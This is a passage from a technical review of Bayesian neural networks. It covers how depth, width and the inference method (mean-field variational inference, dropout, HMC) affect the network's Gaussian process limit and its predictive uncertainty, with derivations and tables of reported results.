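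K₀(x, x′) = σ_b² + σ_w² x·x′/d

Each hidden layer then applies the same step:

Kₗ(x, x′) = σ_b² + σ_w² E[h(z) h(z′)],  l = 1, …, L

Here z and z′ are Gaussian with mean zero, and Kₗ₋₁ gives their variances and covariance. The network's output has kernel K_L, which for L = 1 is the one-hidden-layer kernel from before.

Neal's argument extends to a second hidden layer because the weighted input to each unit there has the same form as the output of a one-hidden-layer network. It is a bias plus a sum over H units, so it becomes a GP with kernel K₁ as the first layer widens. Two units in the second layer use the same first-layer values but have separate weights, so their weighted inputs are uncorrelated. In the limit these inputs are also jointly Gaussian, and therefore independent. The second layer's outputs are then independent and identically distributed, so the central limit theorem applies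 again to their weighted sum.

This version of the argument widens the layers one after another. Matthews and colleagues proved the result for layers that widen together.

The closed forms for ReLU and erf units apply at every layer. An extra layer adds little computation because it only requires one more update to each entry of the kernel matrix, which usually takes less time than solving the linear system.

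### Deeper ReLU networks can be more certain

Take ReLU units without biases, inputs of length 1, first-layer weights of variance 1 and σ_w² = 2 in every later layer. A ReLU unit halves the mean square of its input and σ_w² doubles it again, so the prior variance is 1 at every input and every depth. Only the correlation c between two inputs changes:

cₗ = (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ)/π,  where cos θ = cₗ₋₁

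When two inputs are at right angles, c₀ = 0. If the function is observed without noise at the first input, its variance at the second is 1 − c_L².

| Hidden layers | Correlation of the outputs | Function variance at the second input |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 0.74 | 0.46 |
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.24 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.10 |

Each extra layer reduces the network's predictive uncertainty at inputs it has no data for. ReLU outputs are never negative, so even two unrelated inputs produce hidden values with a positive average product, and this shared part grows from layer to layer. The prior of a deep ReLU network therefore puts most of its probability on functions that hardly change with the direction of the input. Its narrower error bars are overconfident if the true function varies more than that.

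Without biases, depth does not change how the function varies along a ray from the origin. At any depth f(3x) = 3f(x), so a noise-free observation at x also determines the function at 3x.

### Ordered and chaotic networks

Other variances and activation functions can have the opposite effect. Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016), in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, analysed the recursion for wide random networks, mainly with tanh units. The variance of the weighted inputs settles at a value q*, often within four layers. The correlation between two inputs typically takes about 20 layers to settle, and its final value depends on

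χ = σ_w² E[h′(√q* z)²]

where h′ is the slope of the activation function and z is a standard Gaussian. If two inputs have correlation 1 − ε at one layer, for small ε, they have correlation of about 1 − χε at the next. When χ is below 1, nearby inputs become more alike with depth and all correlations tend to 1. This regime is called ordered. When χ is above 1, nearby inputs move apart and the correlations tend to a value c* below 1, in the regime called chaotic. Biases push towards order, because each one adds the same amount at every input, and large weights push towards chaos.

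The effect on error bars is easiest to see if the prior variance is the same in every case. For erf units, Williams's formula keeps it at 1 if σ_b² + 0.465σ_w² = 1. The correlation then follows

cₗ = σ_b² + (2σ_w²/π) arcsin(2cₗ₋₁/3)

and χ = 0.569σ_w². The table shows three such networks with ten hidden layers, again after one noise-free observation. The last two columns give the function variance at a nearby input (c₀ = 0.9) and at a distant one (c₀ = 0.5). Without any hidden layers these variances would be 0.19 and 0.75.

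| Regime | σ_w² | σ_b² | χ | Variance nearby | Variance at a distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered | 1.00 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.0007 | 0.003 |
| Boundary | 1.76 | 0.18 | 1 | 0.14 | 0.34 |
| Chaotic | 2.00 | 0.07 | 1.14 | 0.39 | 0.73 |

The ordered network's prior is close to a distribution over constant functions, so one observation almost determines the function everywhere. With n noisy observations, the function variance is about s²/n at every input, however far from the data. This overconfidence is the same kind that comes from fitting a straight line to nonlinear data, and infinite width doesn't prevent it.

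In the chaotic network, depth doubles the variance at the nearby input. With many more layers, c* is 0.54 for any two distinct inputs, so a nearby observation is no more informative than a distant one. The function variance at a new input then cannot fall below 1 − c* = 0.46, however many noise-free observations are made elsewhere. The error bars therefore stay wide even close to the data, and a plot of that region would show the problem to anyone who takes wide error bars as a sign of good behaviour.

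At the boundary, depth changes the correlations much more slowly. In *Deep Information Propagation*, Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues (2016) calculated how many layers it takes for the differences between inputs to fade. In the ordered regime this depth scale is −1/ln χ, which is about 2 layers for χ = 0.57 and 19 for χ = 0.95, and it becomes infinite at χ = 1. In their experiments on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs), networks trained successfully only if their depth was not much larger than this scale. Dropout, which switches units off at random, removes the boundary because identical inputs with different units switched off no longer have identical outputs.

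*Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes* reports a similar pattern for exact inference in the infinite-width limit, which involves no gradient training. Test accuracy was highest near the boundary and fell more steeply away from it in deeper networks. A GP can use the data only through the differences between its kernel and the constant or nearly constant kernel it approaches at infinite depth. Far from the boundary, these differences eventually become too small, as depth grows, for the computer's arithmetic to resolve.

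For tanh units without biases, the prior variance shrinks towards zero with depth when σ_w is below 1, so the error bars also shrink towards zero at every input, whatever the data.

ReLU networks have no chaotic regime of this kind. The correlations tend to 1 for all variances, and the variances determine the scale of the outputs. The prior variance follows qₗ = σ_b² + σ_w² qₗ₋₁/2, so it converges if σ_w² is below 2 and grows exponentially with depth if σ_w² is above 2. With 50 units per layer, the unscaled default that Foong and colleagues noted, a variance of 1 for every weight, gives σ_w² = 50, so each added layer multiplies the prior variance by at least 25.

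### Depth over width in finite networks

In a finite network, depth makes the output less Gaussian and width makes it more so. For ReLU units without biases, the earlier kurtosis calculation extends to any depth. Let Sₗ be the variance, at one input, of the weighted inputs to the next layer, given the weights of all earlier layers. With σ_w² = 2,

Sₗ = Sₗ₋₁ × (2/H) Σⱼ max(0, gⱼ)²

where the gⱼ are H independent standard Gaussians. Each layer multiplies the variance by an independent random factor with mean 1 and variance 5/H. After L layers E[S²]/E[S]² is (1 + 5/H)^L, so

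excess kurtosis = 3[(1 + 5/H)^L − 1] ≈ 15L/H

when L is much smaller than H. For one hidden layer this is the 15/H found before. Ten layers of 1,000 units have an excess kurtosis of 0.15, the same as a single layer of 100, while ten layers of 100 units have 1.9. To stay equally close to its limit, a network needs its width to grow in proportion to its depth.

When depth and width grow together at a fixed ratio, the output doesn't become Gaussian at all. Hanin and Jiang (2026), in *Bayesian Inference with Shaped Deep Non-linear MLPs*, work out the limit for networks without activation functions. The prior variance at an input is its usual value multiplied by

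exp(−L/H + √(2L/H) G)

with G a standard Gaussian. The average of this factor is 1. At L/H = 0.01 it lies between 0.75 and 1.3 in 95 per cent of draws, and at L/H = 0.1 between 0.38 and 2.2.

It is harder to prove that a network with general activation functions and weights becomes Gaussian as its width H and depth L both grow. Celli proves it if the depth grows no faster than the cube root of log₂ H, which rises only from 2.2 to 2.7 as the width increases from a thousand units to a million. This condition is stricter than necessary for the networks that Celli's sharper L/H bound covers.

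Very deep networks also need a modified activation function. Hanin and Zlokapa (2024) point out in *Bayesian Inference with Deep Weakly Nonlinear Networks* that with weights of variance 1/H and no biases, every tanh layer shrinks its input, so the signal fades to zero as depth and width grow together. They fix this with shaping, which makes each layer nearly linear, with a cubic term proportional to 1/L, so that the nonlinearity of the whole network stays the same as layers are added.

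After conditioning on data, the departure of shaped and linear networks from the GP depends on Ln/H, the depth times the number of training points divided by the width. A network with three layers of 1,000 units has L/H = 0.003, so its prior at any one input is almost exactly Gaussian. But with 100 training points, Ln/H is 0.3, and the posterior can differ noticeably from the GP's.

### What depth does in a linear network

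Without activation functions, a network of any depth computes a linear function of its input, so extra layers add no capacity. Depth still changes the prior, and the posterior can be analyzed in detail. Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2021) first fix all the weights except those of the first layer in *Depth induces scale-averaging in overparameterized linear Bayesian neural networks*. With a single output, the function is then a draw from a GP with kernel λ x·x′/d, where λ depends only on the fixed weights. Averaging over those weights gives a mixture of GPs that differ only in their scale λ. With one hidden layer, λ has a gamma distribution with mean 1 and variance 2/H.

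Conditioning on the data reweights each value of λ in proportion to the marginal likelihood of the GP with that scale. The posterior mean is the average of the GP means. The posterior variance is the average of the GP variances plus the variance of the GP means, by the law of total variance.

Without observation noise, the GP mean is the same for every λ. Depth therefore leaves the mean prediction unchanged and multiplies the function variance by the posterior mean of λ. For one hidden layer, the posterior density of λ is proportional to

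λ^((H−n)/2 − 1) exp(−(Hλ + Q/λ)/2),  with Q = yᵀK⁻¹y

where K is the kernel matrix for λ = 1. If the prior is right about the size of the outputs, Q averages n. When H and n are both large, the density concentrates near the positive solution of

λ² − (1 − n/H) λ − Q/H = 0

The table gives the resulting factor on the function variance.

| Q/n | Width 10 times the data (H = 10n) | Width equal to the data (H = n) |
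|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.93 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1.23 | 2.0 |

The hidden layer widens the error bars if the observed outputs are larger than the prior expects and narrows them if they are smaller. Hanin and Jiang's calculation for deeper networks gives a factor of about

1 + (Q/n − 1) Ln/H

when Ln/H is small. It also holds for shaped nonlinear networks, with the kernel that the nonlinearity produces at infinite width. It assumes noise-free data, a large n and fewer data points than input components. In the example with Ln/H = 0.3, the function variance rises by 15 per cent if Q/n is 1.5 and falls by 15 per cent if Q/n is 0.5.

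*Bayesian Interpolation with Deep Linear Networks* (Hanin and Zlokapa, 2022) reports that, for wide linear networks, the factor tends to Q/n as Ln/H grows without limit. Tuning the output scale of an ordinary GP by maximising the marginal likelihood gives the same value, so depth in a linear network has much the same effect as learning the output scale from the data. If that scale has already been tuned, Q/n = 1 and extra layers leave the error bars unchanged to first order.

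### When the data favour more layers

The marginal likelihood of a linear network never falls with depth to first order in Ln/H. With an activation function it can. Hanin and Jiang work out the case of nearly orthogonal inputs, and for shaped ReLU units, noise-free data and inputs of standard length, adding depth raises the marginal likelihood if

(m − 1)²/4 + a (M − m)/(4π) ≥ 0

Here m is the mean of the squared outputs, M is the squared sum of the outputs divided by n, and a is a positive constant that measures the strength of the nonlinearity. The first term is the gain from adapting the scale. The second favors outputs that share a common value, as one would expect, since ReLU layers make the outputs at different inputs more alike.

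If all the outputs are 1, then M = n and depth raises the marginal likelihood. If half are 1 and half are −1, then m = 1 and M = 0, so depth lowers it. The same holds for any outputs standardised to mean 0 and variance 1. Orthogonal inputs are a special case because the outputs at different inputs share only their average. Real inputs have clusters and directions that a deeper kernel may suit better.

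Theory is weakest for the networks people use, which are nonlinear, deep and finite in width. *Kernel Renormalization in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks* (2026) observes that much is known about networks that lack one of these properties. For networks with all three, we have to rely on experiments where theory is lacking.

### A controlled comparison of depths

Adding a layer usually changes both the covariances and the tails of the prior, so simply comparing depths mixes the two effects. Pleiss and Cunningham separated them using the deep Gaussian processes from their width experiments. They proved that these models have heavier tails and a sharper peak at zero than a GP with the same covariances. Their argument also shows that adding a layer while keeping the covariances the same makes the tails heavier and the peak sharper.

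They then compared a plain GP with two- and three-layer deep GPs, all with matching prior means and covariances. The set-up was otherwise the same as in the width experiments. The table shows the average test log likelihood, where higher is better.

| Data set | Training points | Plain GP | Two layers | Three layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yacht | 231 | −0.532 | −0.520 | −0.482 |
| Boston | 378 | −0.890 | −0.684 | −0.609 |
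| Energy | 576 | −0.477 | −0.434 | −0.383 |
| Concrete | 772 | −0.663 | −0.573 | −0.620 |
| Power | 1,000 | −0.249 | −0.260 | −0.251 |
| PolTele | 1,000 | −0.476 | −0.381 | −0.318 |

Three layers did best on four data sets, two layers on Concrete, and the plain GP on Power, by 0.002. Adding depth generally helped here, whereas adding width had made the same kind of model worse. Both results suggest that less Gaussian priors do better, at least on small data sets.

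This is weaker support for deep BNNs than it may seem, because every layer of a deep GP has unlimited capacity. The experiment also held the covariances fixed, whereas adding a layer to a BNN changes them. As with width, the gains may also come from a more accurate mean, and they don't show that the error bars were wider.

### Choosing L in practice

The best depth seems to depend on the amount of data. *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes* lists the depth and variances that gave the best validation accuracy for infinitely wide networks, treating the class labels as numbers to predict:

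| Training images | Best depth, ReLU | Best depth, tanh |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1,000 | 20 | 20 |
| MNIST, 10,000 | 7 | 2 |
| MNIST, 50,000 | 1 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10, 1,000 | 7 | 50 |
| CIFAR-10, 10,000 | 5 | 7 |
| CIFAR-10, 45,000 | 3 | 3 |

With the most data, one hidden layer was enough for MNIST and three for CIFAR-10. This may be because depth acts mainly as a prior assumption about the function, which matters less as data accumulate. But the search varied depth and variances together and scored them by accuracy, so the table is a poor guide to error bars. The same paper did find that, for a network with three hidden layers, predicted variance was strongly correlated with actual squared error.

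For a regression problem with up to a few thousand points, the kernel recursion makes it quick to compute the GP at several depths, say one, two, three and five hidden layers, before sampling any weights. The weight and bias variances need tuning separately at each depth, since a pair that works for one hidden layer may lie far into the ordered or chaotic regime for ten. Printing the prior correlation between a few typical pairs of inputs also helps. If nearly all the correlations are close to 1, the predictive uncertainty will be small everywhere, and if neighbouring inputs are barely more correlated than distant ones, the model will learn little from the data.

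An extra layer is worth keeping if it improves the log score on held-out data by more than the standard error of the difference. A badly scaled or chaotic prior also widens the error bars, so wider error bars alone are not a reason to keep the layer. If two depths score about equally, the shallower network is preferable because it is easier to sample and, at a given width, closer to its GP limit.

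The width needs checking again at the chosen depth. With one hidden layer, the prior covariances equal those of the limit at any width. With more layers they generally match only approximately, because the second layer applies a nonlinear function to the first layer's random kernel. The earlier argument that a narrow network is on average at least as certain as its GP relied on equal covariances, so it does not hold exactly for deeper networks. The doubling test from the previous section still works, but it should start from a larger width. If 100 units were enough for one hidden layer, 300 per layer is a reasonable first guess for three.

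Under mean-field inference, the effect of depth is a separate question.

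## Choosing an inference method that keeps the uncertainty

The same network with the same prior can appear to respond to width and depth in opposite ways, depending on how one approximates the posterior. Under mean-field variational inference (MFVI), a ReLU network with one hidden layer cannot be much less certain between two clusters of data than at them, however many units it has. With other activation functions, MFVI makes a very wide network's predictions nearly independent of the data. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) avoids both problems in principle, but its error bars are also wrong if the chain explores too little of the posterior.

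### What mean-field inference leaves out

MFVI adjusts the mean and variance of each weight to maximise the evidence lower bound (ELBO):

ELBO(q) = E_q[log p(D | w)] − KL(q ‖ p)

Here q is the approximate posterior. The first term rewards settings that fit the data. The second, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far q is from the prior p. For a weight with a standard Gaussian prior, this divergence equals ½(m² + v − 1 − log v), where m and v are the weight's mean and variance under q.

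A regression with two weights shows how a mean-field approximation, which treats the weights as independent, distorts predictive uncertainty. Let f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with prior variance 1 for each weight, and take 100 observations at the input (1, 1) with noise variance 1. The data constrain the sum of the weights but not their difference. The inverse of the exact posterior covariance matrix has 101 on the diagonal and 100 off it, so the exact function variance is 0.010 at (1, 1) and 2 at (1, −1). The best mean-field approximation gives each weight variance 1/101, so its function variance is 0.020 at both inputs. This is about twice the exact value at (1, 1), where the data are, and about a hundredth of it at (1, −1), where there are none. *The Impact of Likelihood Tempering on the Limiting Predictive Moments* (Zhang and Randrianarisoa, 2026) cites a proof that mean-field errs in the same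 two directions in Bayesian linear regression generally.

Monte Carlo dropout is an alternative that needs less computation. It applies dropout during both training and prediction, and uses the spread of repeated predictions as the error bar. Some researchers interpret it as a form of variational inference.

### Why the error bar cannot widen between two clusters

Foong and colleagues proved that both methods fail for one hidden layer of ReLU units. Write aⱼ(x) for the weighted input to unit j. Because the weights are independent, the contributions of different units are independent too, and their variances add up:

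Var f(x) = Var[b] + Σⱼ ( Var[vⱼ] E[h(aⱼ(x))²] + E[vⱼ]² Var[h(aⱼ(x))] )

If dropout leaves the inputs alone, the hidden weights are fixed numbers and the last term is zero. The remaining terms are a sum of squared ReLUs of straight lines. Each squared ReLU is convex, so the sum is too, which means that it never rises above the straight line joining two of its points anywhere between them. The variance at any point between two clusters therefore cannot exceed the larger of the variances at the clusters.

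Under MFVI, aⱼ(x) is Gaussian. With a single input, its mean is a straight line in x, and its variance has the form A + Bx², which is smallest at the origin. Both E[h(a)²] and Var[h(a)] increase with the mean of a and with its variance. Now take clusters at p and q on opposite sides of the origin, and a point r between them that is closer to the origin than either. The variance of aⱼ is smaller at r than at both clusters, and its mean at r is no higher than at one of them. Each unit therefore contributes no more variance at r than it does at one of the clusters. That cluster may differ from unit to unit, so the sum over units gives

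Var f(r) ≤ Var f(p) + Var f(q)

The bound does not depend on the width, the prior or the training objective, so a better optimiser cannot avoid it. It also applies to every other method that uses independent Gaussians for the weights.

In the earlier Gaussian process (GP) example with observations at −1 and 1, the exact function variance was 0.0099 at the observations and 0.070 at their midpoint. A mean-field network that matched the exact variance at the observations could have a variance of at most 0.0198 at the midpoint, or 28 per cent of the exact value. Under the same condition, dropout could reach at most 14 per cent.

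The network of two ReLU units that fitted |x| shows how treating the biases as independent loses uncertainty. Its unknown bend position p entered the output bias and both hidden biases. Beyond −1 and 1 the changes cancelled, so p could vary freely without spoiling the fit. If the three biases vary independently, their changes no longer cancel. At x = 0 both units are off and only the output bias contributes variance, but at x = 2 a hidden bias does too. Any variance in the gap therefore appears in full at the data, where the likelihood penalises it.

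To check that the optimiser was not the cause, Foong and colleagues fitted networks of 50 units directly to a target variance curve with a hump in the middle. Both approximations gave too little variance near the origin and too much further out. On the two-cluster problem described earlier, the standard deviation over the plotted region rose to roughly 10 for the limiting GP and 9 for HMC, compared with 1.2 for dropout and 0.4 for MFVI.

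A convex variance can be correct. Exact Bayesian linear regression has one, and the exact error bar of a ReLU network was narrowest in the gap when the observations were at 9 and 11. MFVI is wrong when it misses uncertainty that the exact posterior has in the gap.

The appendix to *Liberty or Depth* (2020) lists the theorem's limits. It covers only certain lines through the input space, so it may no longer apply to a gap after the inputs are shifted or rotated. With many inputs, the corresponding bound adds up the variances at all corners of a box around the point. A box in 10 dimensions has 1,024 corners, so the bound is very loose. The theorem also concerns the network's raw outputs, so it doesn't directly limit uncertainty about which class an input belongs to. However, Foong and colleagues found similar behaviour on lines between random points and in five dimensions, where the theorem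 doesn't guarantee it.

### Whether depth cures it

The theorem no longer holds with two hidden layers. Foong and colleagues proved that, for any continuous mean function g(x) and variance function v(x) on a bounded region, some mean-field network with two hidden layers approximates both as closely as one likes. In their construction, the second hidden layer has two units. The weights before it have almost no variance, so the two units compute nearly deterministic functions, one equal to g(x) up to a constant and the other to √v(x). The output weight of the second unit has mean 0 and variance 1, so that unit adds variance v(x) without changing the mean.

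Farquhar, Smith and Gal, in *Liberty or Depth*, extended this from the mean and variance to the whole predictive density at each input. They argued that a deep network doesn't need correlated weights, because multiplying layers creates correlations. In a network without activation functions, the weight matrices multiply into a single matrix. Two of its entries might be a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ and a₁c₁ + a₂c₂. Both contain a₁, so they are correlated even if all six weights are independent, provided b₁ and c₁ have nonzero means. With three weight matrices (two hidden layers), any pair of entries can be correlated. They proved a partial version of this result for networks with piecewise-linear activations such as leaky ReLU.

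These results show that a good mean-field posterior exists, but Farquhar and colleagues state explicitly that they don't establish that variational inference will find it. The construction needs weights with almost no variance, and the KL term includes −½ log v for each weight with variance v, which grows without limit as v approaches zero. When Foong and colleagues started the optimiser at a deep mean-field solution that already had the right uncertainty in the gap, maximising the ELBO removed that uncertainty, so the objective is at least partly responsible.

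They also measured the ratio of the GP's standard deviation to the approximation's at 300 points on a line through the two clusters, for networks with 1 to 10 hidden layers of 50 units. A ratio of 1 means agreement. HMC stayed close to 1 with one and two layers, the only depths at which they could be confident it had converged. MFVI and dropout were often overconfident by a factor of about 10 between the clusters and somewhat underconfident at the clusters themselves, and adding layers did not help.

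Other measurements suggest that ignoring correlations between weights matters less in deeper networks. Farquhar and colleagues used HMC to sample posteriors for networks of about 1,000 weights on a two-class problem, at depths from 1 to 10. They fitted one Gaussian with correlations and one without (mean-field) to a single peak of each posterior. The extra error from ignoring correlations was large with one hidden layer and almost vanished with several. However, the chains became less reliable with depth, judging by the accuracy of the ReLU networks, which fell from 99 per cent with one layer to 75 per cent with ten. In very small networks trained on the Iris flower data, mean-field matched a fully correlated Gaussian with two or more hidden layers.

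The collected comparisons on ImageNet photographs show little difference in accuracy between methods with and without correlations. The results for calibration error are mixed. It was 0.046 without correlations and 0.020 with them for one large network, and 0.057 and 0.028 for another, but in a third comparison the method without correlations did better.

None of this contradicts the regression results. The posterior can have a peak where the weights are nearly uncorrelated, even if maximizing the ELBO leads to a different solution. Classification scores also depend only weakly on function variance away from the data. A blog post on the paper, OATML's *Is Mean-field Good Enough for Variational Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks?* (2020), acknowledges that mean-field is probably too restrictive in small networks.

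*Liberty or Depth* includes one regression example in which depth helps. With 1,500 points in two clusters and 100 leaky ReLU units per layer, three hidden layers gave visibly wider error bars in the gap between the clusters than one layer did, though still narrower than HMC's. The result comes from a single run and depends on a temperature of 65, chosen after trying values between 0.1 and 100. The temperature changes the balance between prior and data, and a value of 1 gives the ordinary objective. Foong and colleagues did not make such adjustments because they wanted to compare each approximation with the exact posterior of the same model.

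Foong and colleagues tested the practical consequence with active learning. They trained on 5 random points from a naval propulsion data set with 14 input variables, then added 50 more, each time choosing the point with the largest predictive variance. The table gives the test error, with the error for randomly chosen points in brackets. Always predicting the mean would give an error of about 1.

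| Hidden layers | Limiting GP | MFVI | Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 (0.12) | 0.94 (0.15) | 0.69 (0.22) |
| 2 | 0.04 (0.13) | 0.46 (0.23) | 0.36 (0.35) |
| 3 | 0.04 (0.15) | 0.35 (0.28) | 0.38 (0.43) |
| 4 | 0.05 (0.16) | 0.31 (0.32) | 0.45 (0.47) |

Choosing points by the GP's error bars cut the error to about a third of what random points gave, at every depth. With one layer, choosing points by MFVI's error bars was much worse than choosing at random, because the method kept sampling clusters far from the origin and missed nearer ones. With more layers, it was no longer worse than random but not clearly better, and MFVI's error on random points doubled from one layer to four.

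### Wide mean-field networks return to the prior

Adding units to a mean-field network eventually causes the opposite problem. *Wide Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data* proves that, with Gaussian noise and an odd activation function, the best mean-field approximation converges to the prior as the width grows. An odd function satisfies h(−a) = −h(a), as tanh and erf do. A version of the theorem also covers the sigmoid, which is odd apart from a constant. The result holds at any depth and for any fixed data set.

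The argument for the mean with one hidden layer takes three steps. Give every weight a standard Gaussian prior and put the factor 1/√H in the network. Independent weights have a product whose mean is the product of their means, so

E f(x) = (1/√H) Σⱼ E[vⱼ] E[h(aⱼ(x))]

If the hidden weights and biases have mean zero, the output of an odd activation function averages to zero. The prediction can therefore differ from zero only if the means of both the hidden and the output weights change.

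Each shift m costs ½m² in the KL term. If the total KL divergence is K, the sum of all squared shifts is at most 2K. For an activation function with slope at most 1 and d inputs, this limits the size of the mean prediction to

(2K/√H)(1 + |x|/√d)

Finally, K stays bounded as the width grows. The prior is a candidate for q with a KL divergence of zero, so the best approximation must improve on the prior's expected log-likelihood by at least K. The data set limits that improvement. Because K is bounded, the mean prediction shrinks at least as fast as 1/√H. A similar bound shows that the variance returns to its prior value.

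The exact posterior escapes because it determines the function through joint adjustments of many weights, and MFVI discards exactly these.

In an experiment with two observations, at −1 and +1, the mean prediction of networks with more than about 1,000 units was within roughly 0.01 of zero. On two real data sets about concrete, the error of tanh networks rose steadily with width. An output bias, if the network has one, can still learn the average of the observations.

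The theorem doesn't cover ReLU because ReLU is not an odd function. Its average output is positive and varies with x, so tiny equal shifts in all the output weights can add up to a nonzero function of x with only a small penalty for moving away from the prior. The paper constructs a data set on which a ReLU network with about four million units still follows the data. On the other data sets tested, ReLU networks also fitted worse as they widened, though some showed little sign of returning to the prior.

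As a tanh network gets wider, its mean-field error bars grow towards those of the GP prior, which has not been conditioned on any data. Their growth therefore doesn't show that extra units cure overconfidence.

### The linear case in numbers

Without activation functions, all of this has simple formulas. Take 10 inputs that are uncorrelated and have mean square 1 in the training data, with n = 100 and s² = 1, and predict at an input whose squared length |x|² is 10. Zhang and Randrianarisoa give the limiting function variances for one hidden layer:

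exact: |x|²/(n/s² + d) = 10/110 = 0.091

mean-field: |x|²/d = 10/10 = 1

The exact standard deviation is 0.30 and the mean-field one is 1, the same as before seeing the data. The exact mean prediction is 0.91 times the least-squares prediction, and the mean-field one is zero.

The width at which the mean disappears can also be calculated. Representing a linear function with coefficient vector β adds at least √(dH) |β| to the KL divergence and at most (n/s²)|β̂||β| to the expected log-likelihood, where β̂ holds the least-squares coefficients. Both bounds are proportional to |β|, so β = 0 is optimal once the first exceeds the second. If |β̂| = 1, which makes the signal as large as the noise, this happens at H = 100²/10 = 1,000. At that width the network predicts zero everywhere and its function variance is 0.90, and with 10,000 units the variance is 0.99. The threshold grows with the square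 of n, so 1,000 data points would raise it to 100,000 units. Below the threshold, a single hidden unit produces the entire mean prediction, and all the others keep a mean of zero.

### Weighting the likelihood more as the network widens

A common remedy is to give the data more weight by multiplying the log-likelihood by 1/T, with a temperature T below 1. This is equivalent to multiplying the KL term by T. Zhang and Randrianarisoa asked how fast T must fall as the width H grows, and studied schedules of the form T = τ/H^c for linear networks with one hidden layer.

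As the network widens, T must shrink faster to preserve the data's effect on the variance than to preserve their effect on the mean. Tempering reduces the penalty on a mean function to T√(dH) |β| and leaves the gain unchanged. The penalty and the gain balance when T shrinks as 1/√H, so c must be at least 1/2 for the mean. The variance of each unit's weights depends on the data only through n/(s²HT), which vanishes with increasing width unless T shrinks at least as fast as 1/H. So c must be at least 1 for the data to affect the variance.

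For the example above, with |β̂| = 1, the limits are:

| Schedule | Mean, relative to least squares | Function variance |
|---|---|---|
| c below 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| c = 1/2, τ = 2.9 | 0.91 | 1 |
| c between 1/2 and 1 | 1 | 1 |
| c = 1, τ = 10.1 | 1 | 0.091 |
| c above 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Exact posterior | 0.91 | 0.091 |

By the time the variance starts to change, the mean has moved past its exact value to the least-squares prediction, which ignores the prior. No schedule of this form restores both the mean and the variance to their exact values.

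How much this matters depends on how strongly the data outweigh the prior. In the example, the schedule with c = 1 gives a mean that is off by only 10 per cent. Zhang and Randrianarisoa's simulation had 2 inputs, 40 points and noise variance 20, which gives prior and data equal weight. There the exact mean at the test input was 1.03 and the least-squares prediction was 2.05. The gap is twice the exact standard deviation, so an error bar of the right width around the least-squares prediction would be badly misplaced.

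One published rule multiplies the likelihood by the ratio of the number of weights to the number of data points. With the prior held fixed, this corresponds to c = 1 with τ = n/(d + 1). In the example, the formulas then give a limiting variance of 0.083, close to the exact 0.091. But n cancels out of the formula, so the variance would still be 0.083 with 10,000 points, when the exact value is 0.001.

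The theory covers only linear networks and describes the best mean-field solution, which training may not reach. Networks can also need to be extremely wide before they approach the limits. With c = 0.95, the variance in the simulation fell to 0.29 at around 1,000 units, near the exact value of 0.25, and then rose to only 0.36 by 268 million units.

### When HMC looks overconfident

In *Understanding the Trade-offs in Accuracy and Uncertainty Quantification*, Sheinkman and Wade found that HMC had the worse error bars, despite these defects in the alternative. They drew 500 inputs uniformly between 0 and 2, with outputs sin(10x)x² plus Gaussian noise, and standardised the inputs. They fitted networks with ReLU or sigmoid units, and with Gaussian or heavier-tailed Student-t priors scaled by width. For each network, they measured the prediction error at 100 new points and the coverage of nominal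 95 per cent intervals, both for the true function and for new observations.

The width experiment used networks with one hidden layer of 20, 200, 1,000 or 2,000 units. HMC predicted more accurately than MFVI for every combination of activation function and width, but its intervals for the true function were too narrow and became worse as the network widened. MFVI had better coverage, except with sigmoid activations, Student-t priors and 2,000 units. The sigmoid MFVI networks with 1,000 and 2,000 units had returned to the prior, as the theorem predicts. Sheinkman and Wade judged MFVI with ReLU units the best compromise for wide networks.

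The depth experiment used networks with 1 to 6 hidden layers of 20 units each. MFVI's accuracy and coverage generally improved with depth, but dropped sharply at five layers for one prior with each activation function. HMC got worse with depth when the networks had ReLU units, and its running time rose more than 15-fold. With sigmoid units, HMC didn't improve with depth, and its running time rose more than 30-fold.

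To test extrapolation, the networks were trained on the 370 points between −1.7 and 1.7 on the standardised scale and tested on the 130 points further out. HMC with ReLU units had the lowest error, but its coverage was almost zero. At 200 units, predictive uncertainty did not widen beyond the data as expected with either HMC or MFVI. The widest ReLU networks did best with MFVI.

Sheinkman and Wade suggest that HMC's narrow intervals could come from poor mixing, meaning the chain moves too slowly between regions of the posterior to represent all of them. The run lengths make this plausible. In the first version of their paper, *The Architecture and Evaluation of Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025), each chain had 1,000 warm-up steps, followed by 1,000 samples for 20 units and 2,000 samples for the wider networks. At 2,000 units, the chain has to explore about 6,000 dimensions. Poor mixing is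 also a good explanation for the results of Farquhar and colleagues, whose sampled accuracy fell with depth.

The case is weaker for width. Sheinkman and Wade ran HMC from ten random starting points on a network 20 units wide and combined the runs, but neither error nor coverage improved considerably. If separate chains had been stuck in different regions, combining them should have widened the intervals. However, this check is weak evidence about networks 2,000 units wide, and ten chains can share the same fault.

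The theorem of Hron and colleagues does not prove that poor mixing is the explanation. It implies that the exact error bars converge as the width grows, but they could still have poor coverage. With one hidden layer of ReLU units, the paper's Gaussian prior gives the same limiting kernel as the earlier two-point example, plus 0.25 for the output bias. Functions drawn from this GP have slopes with a standard deviation of about 0.7, while the slope of the true function reaches about 20 on the standardised scale, so the GP would treat most of the oscillation as noise.

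A rough calculation shows that the exact answer in the limit is extremely overconfident on these data. It treats the GP as a smoothing spline, a curve with a penalty on bending, and assumes a noise standard deviation of 0.25. Near x = 1.9 the oscillation has an amplitude of about 3.5, but the GP's mean would reproduce only about a tenth of it, with a function standard deviation of about 0.02. A finite network can adapt its kernel and fit much better, but it loses that ability as it widens. Exact inference could therefore also lose coverage with width, although its prediction errors would have to grow too.

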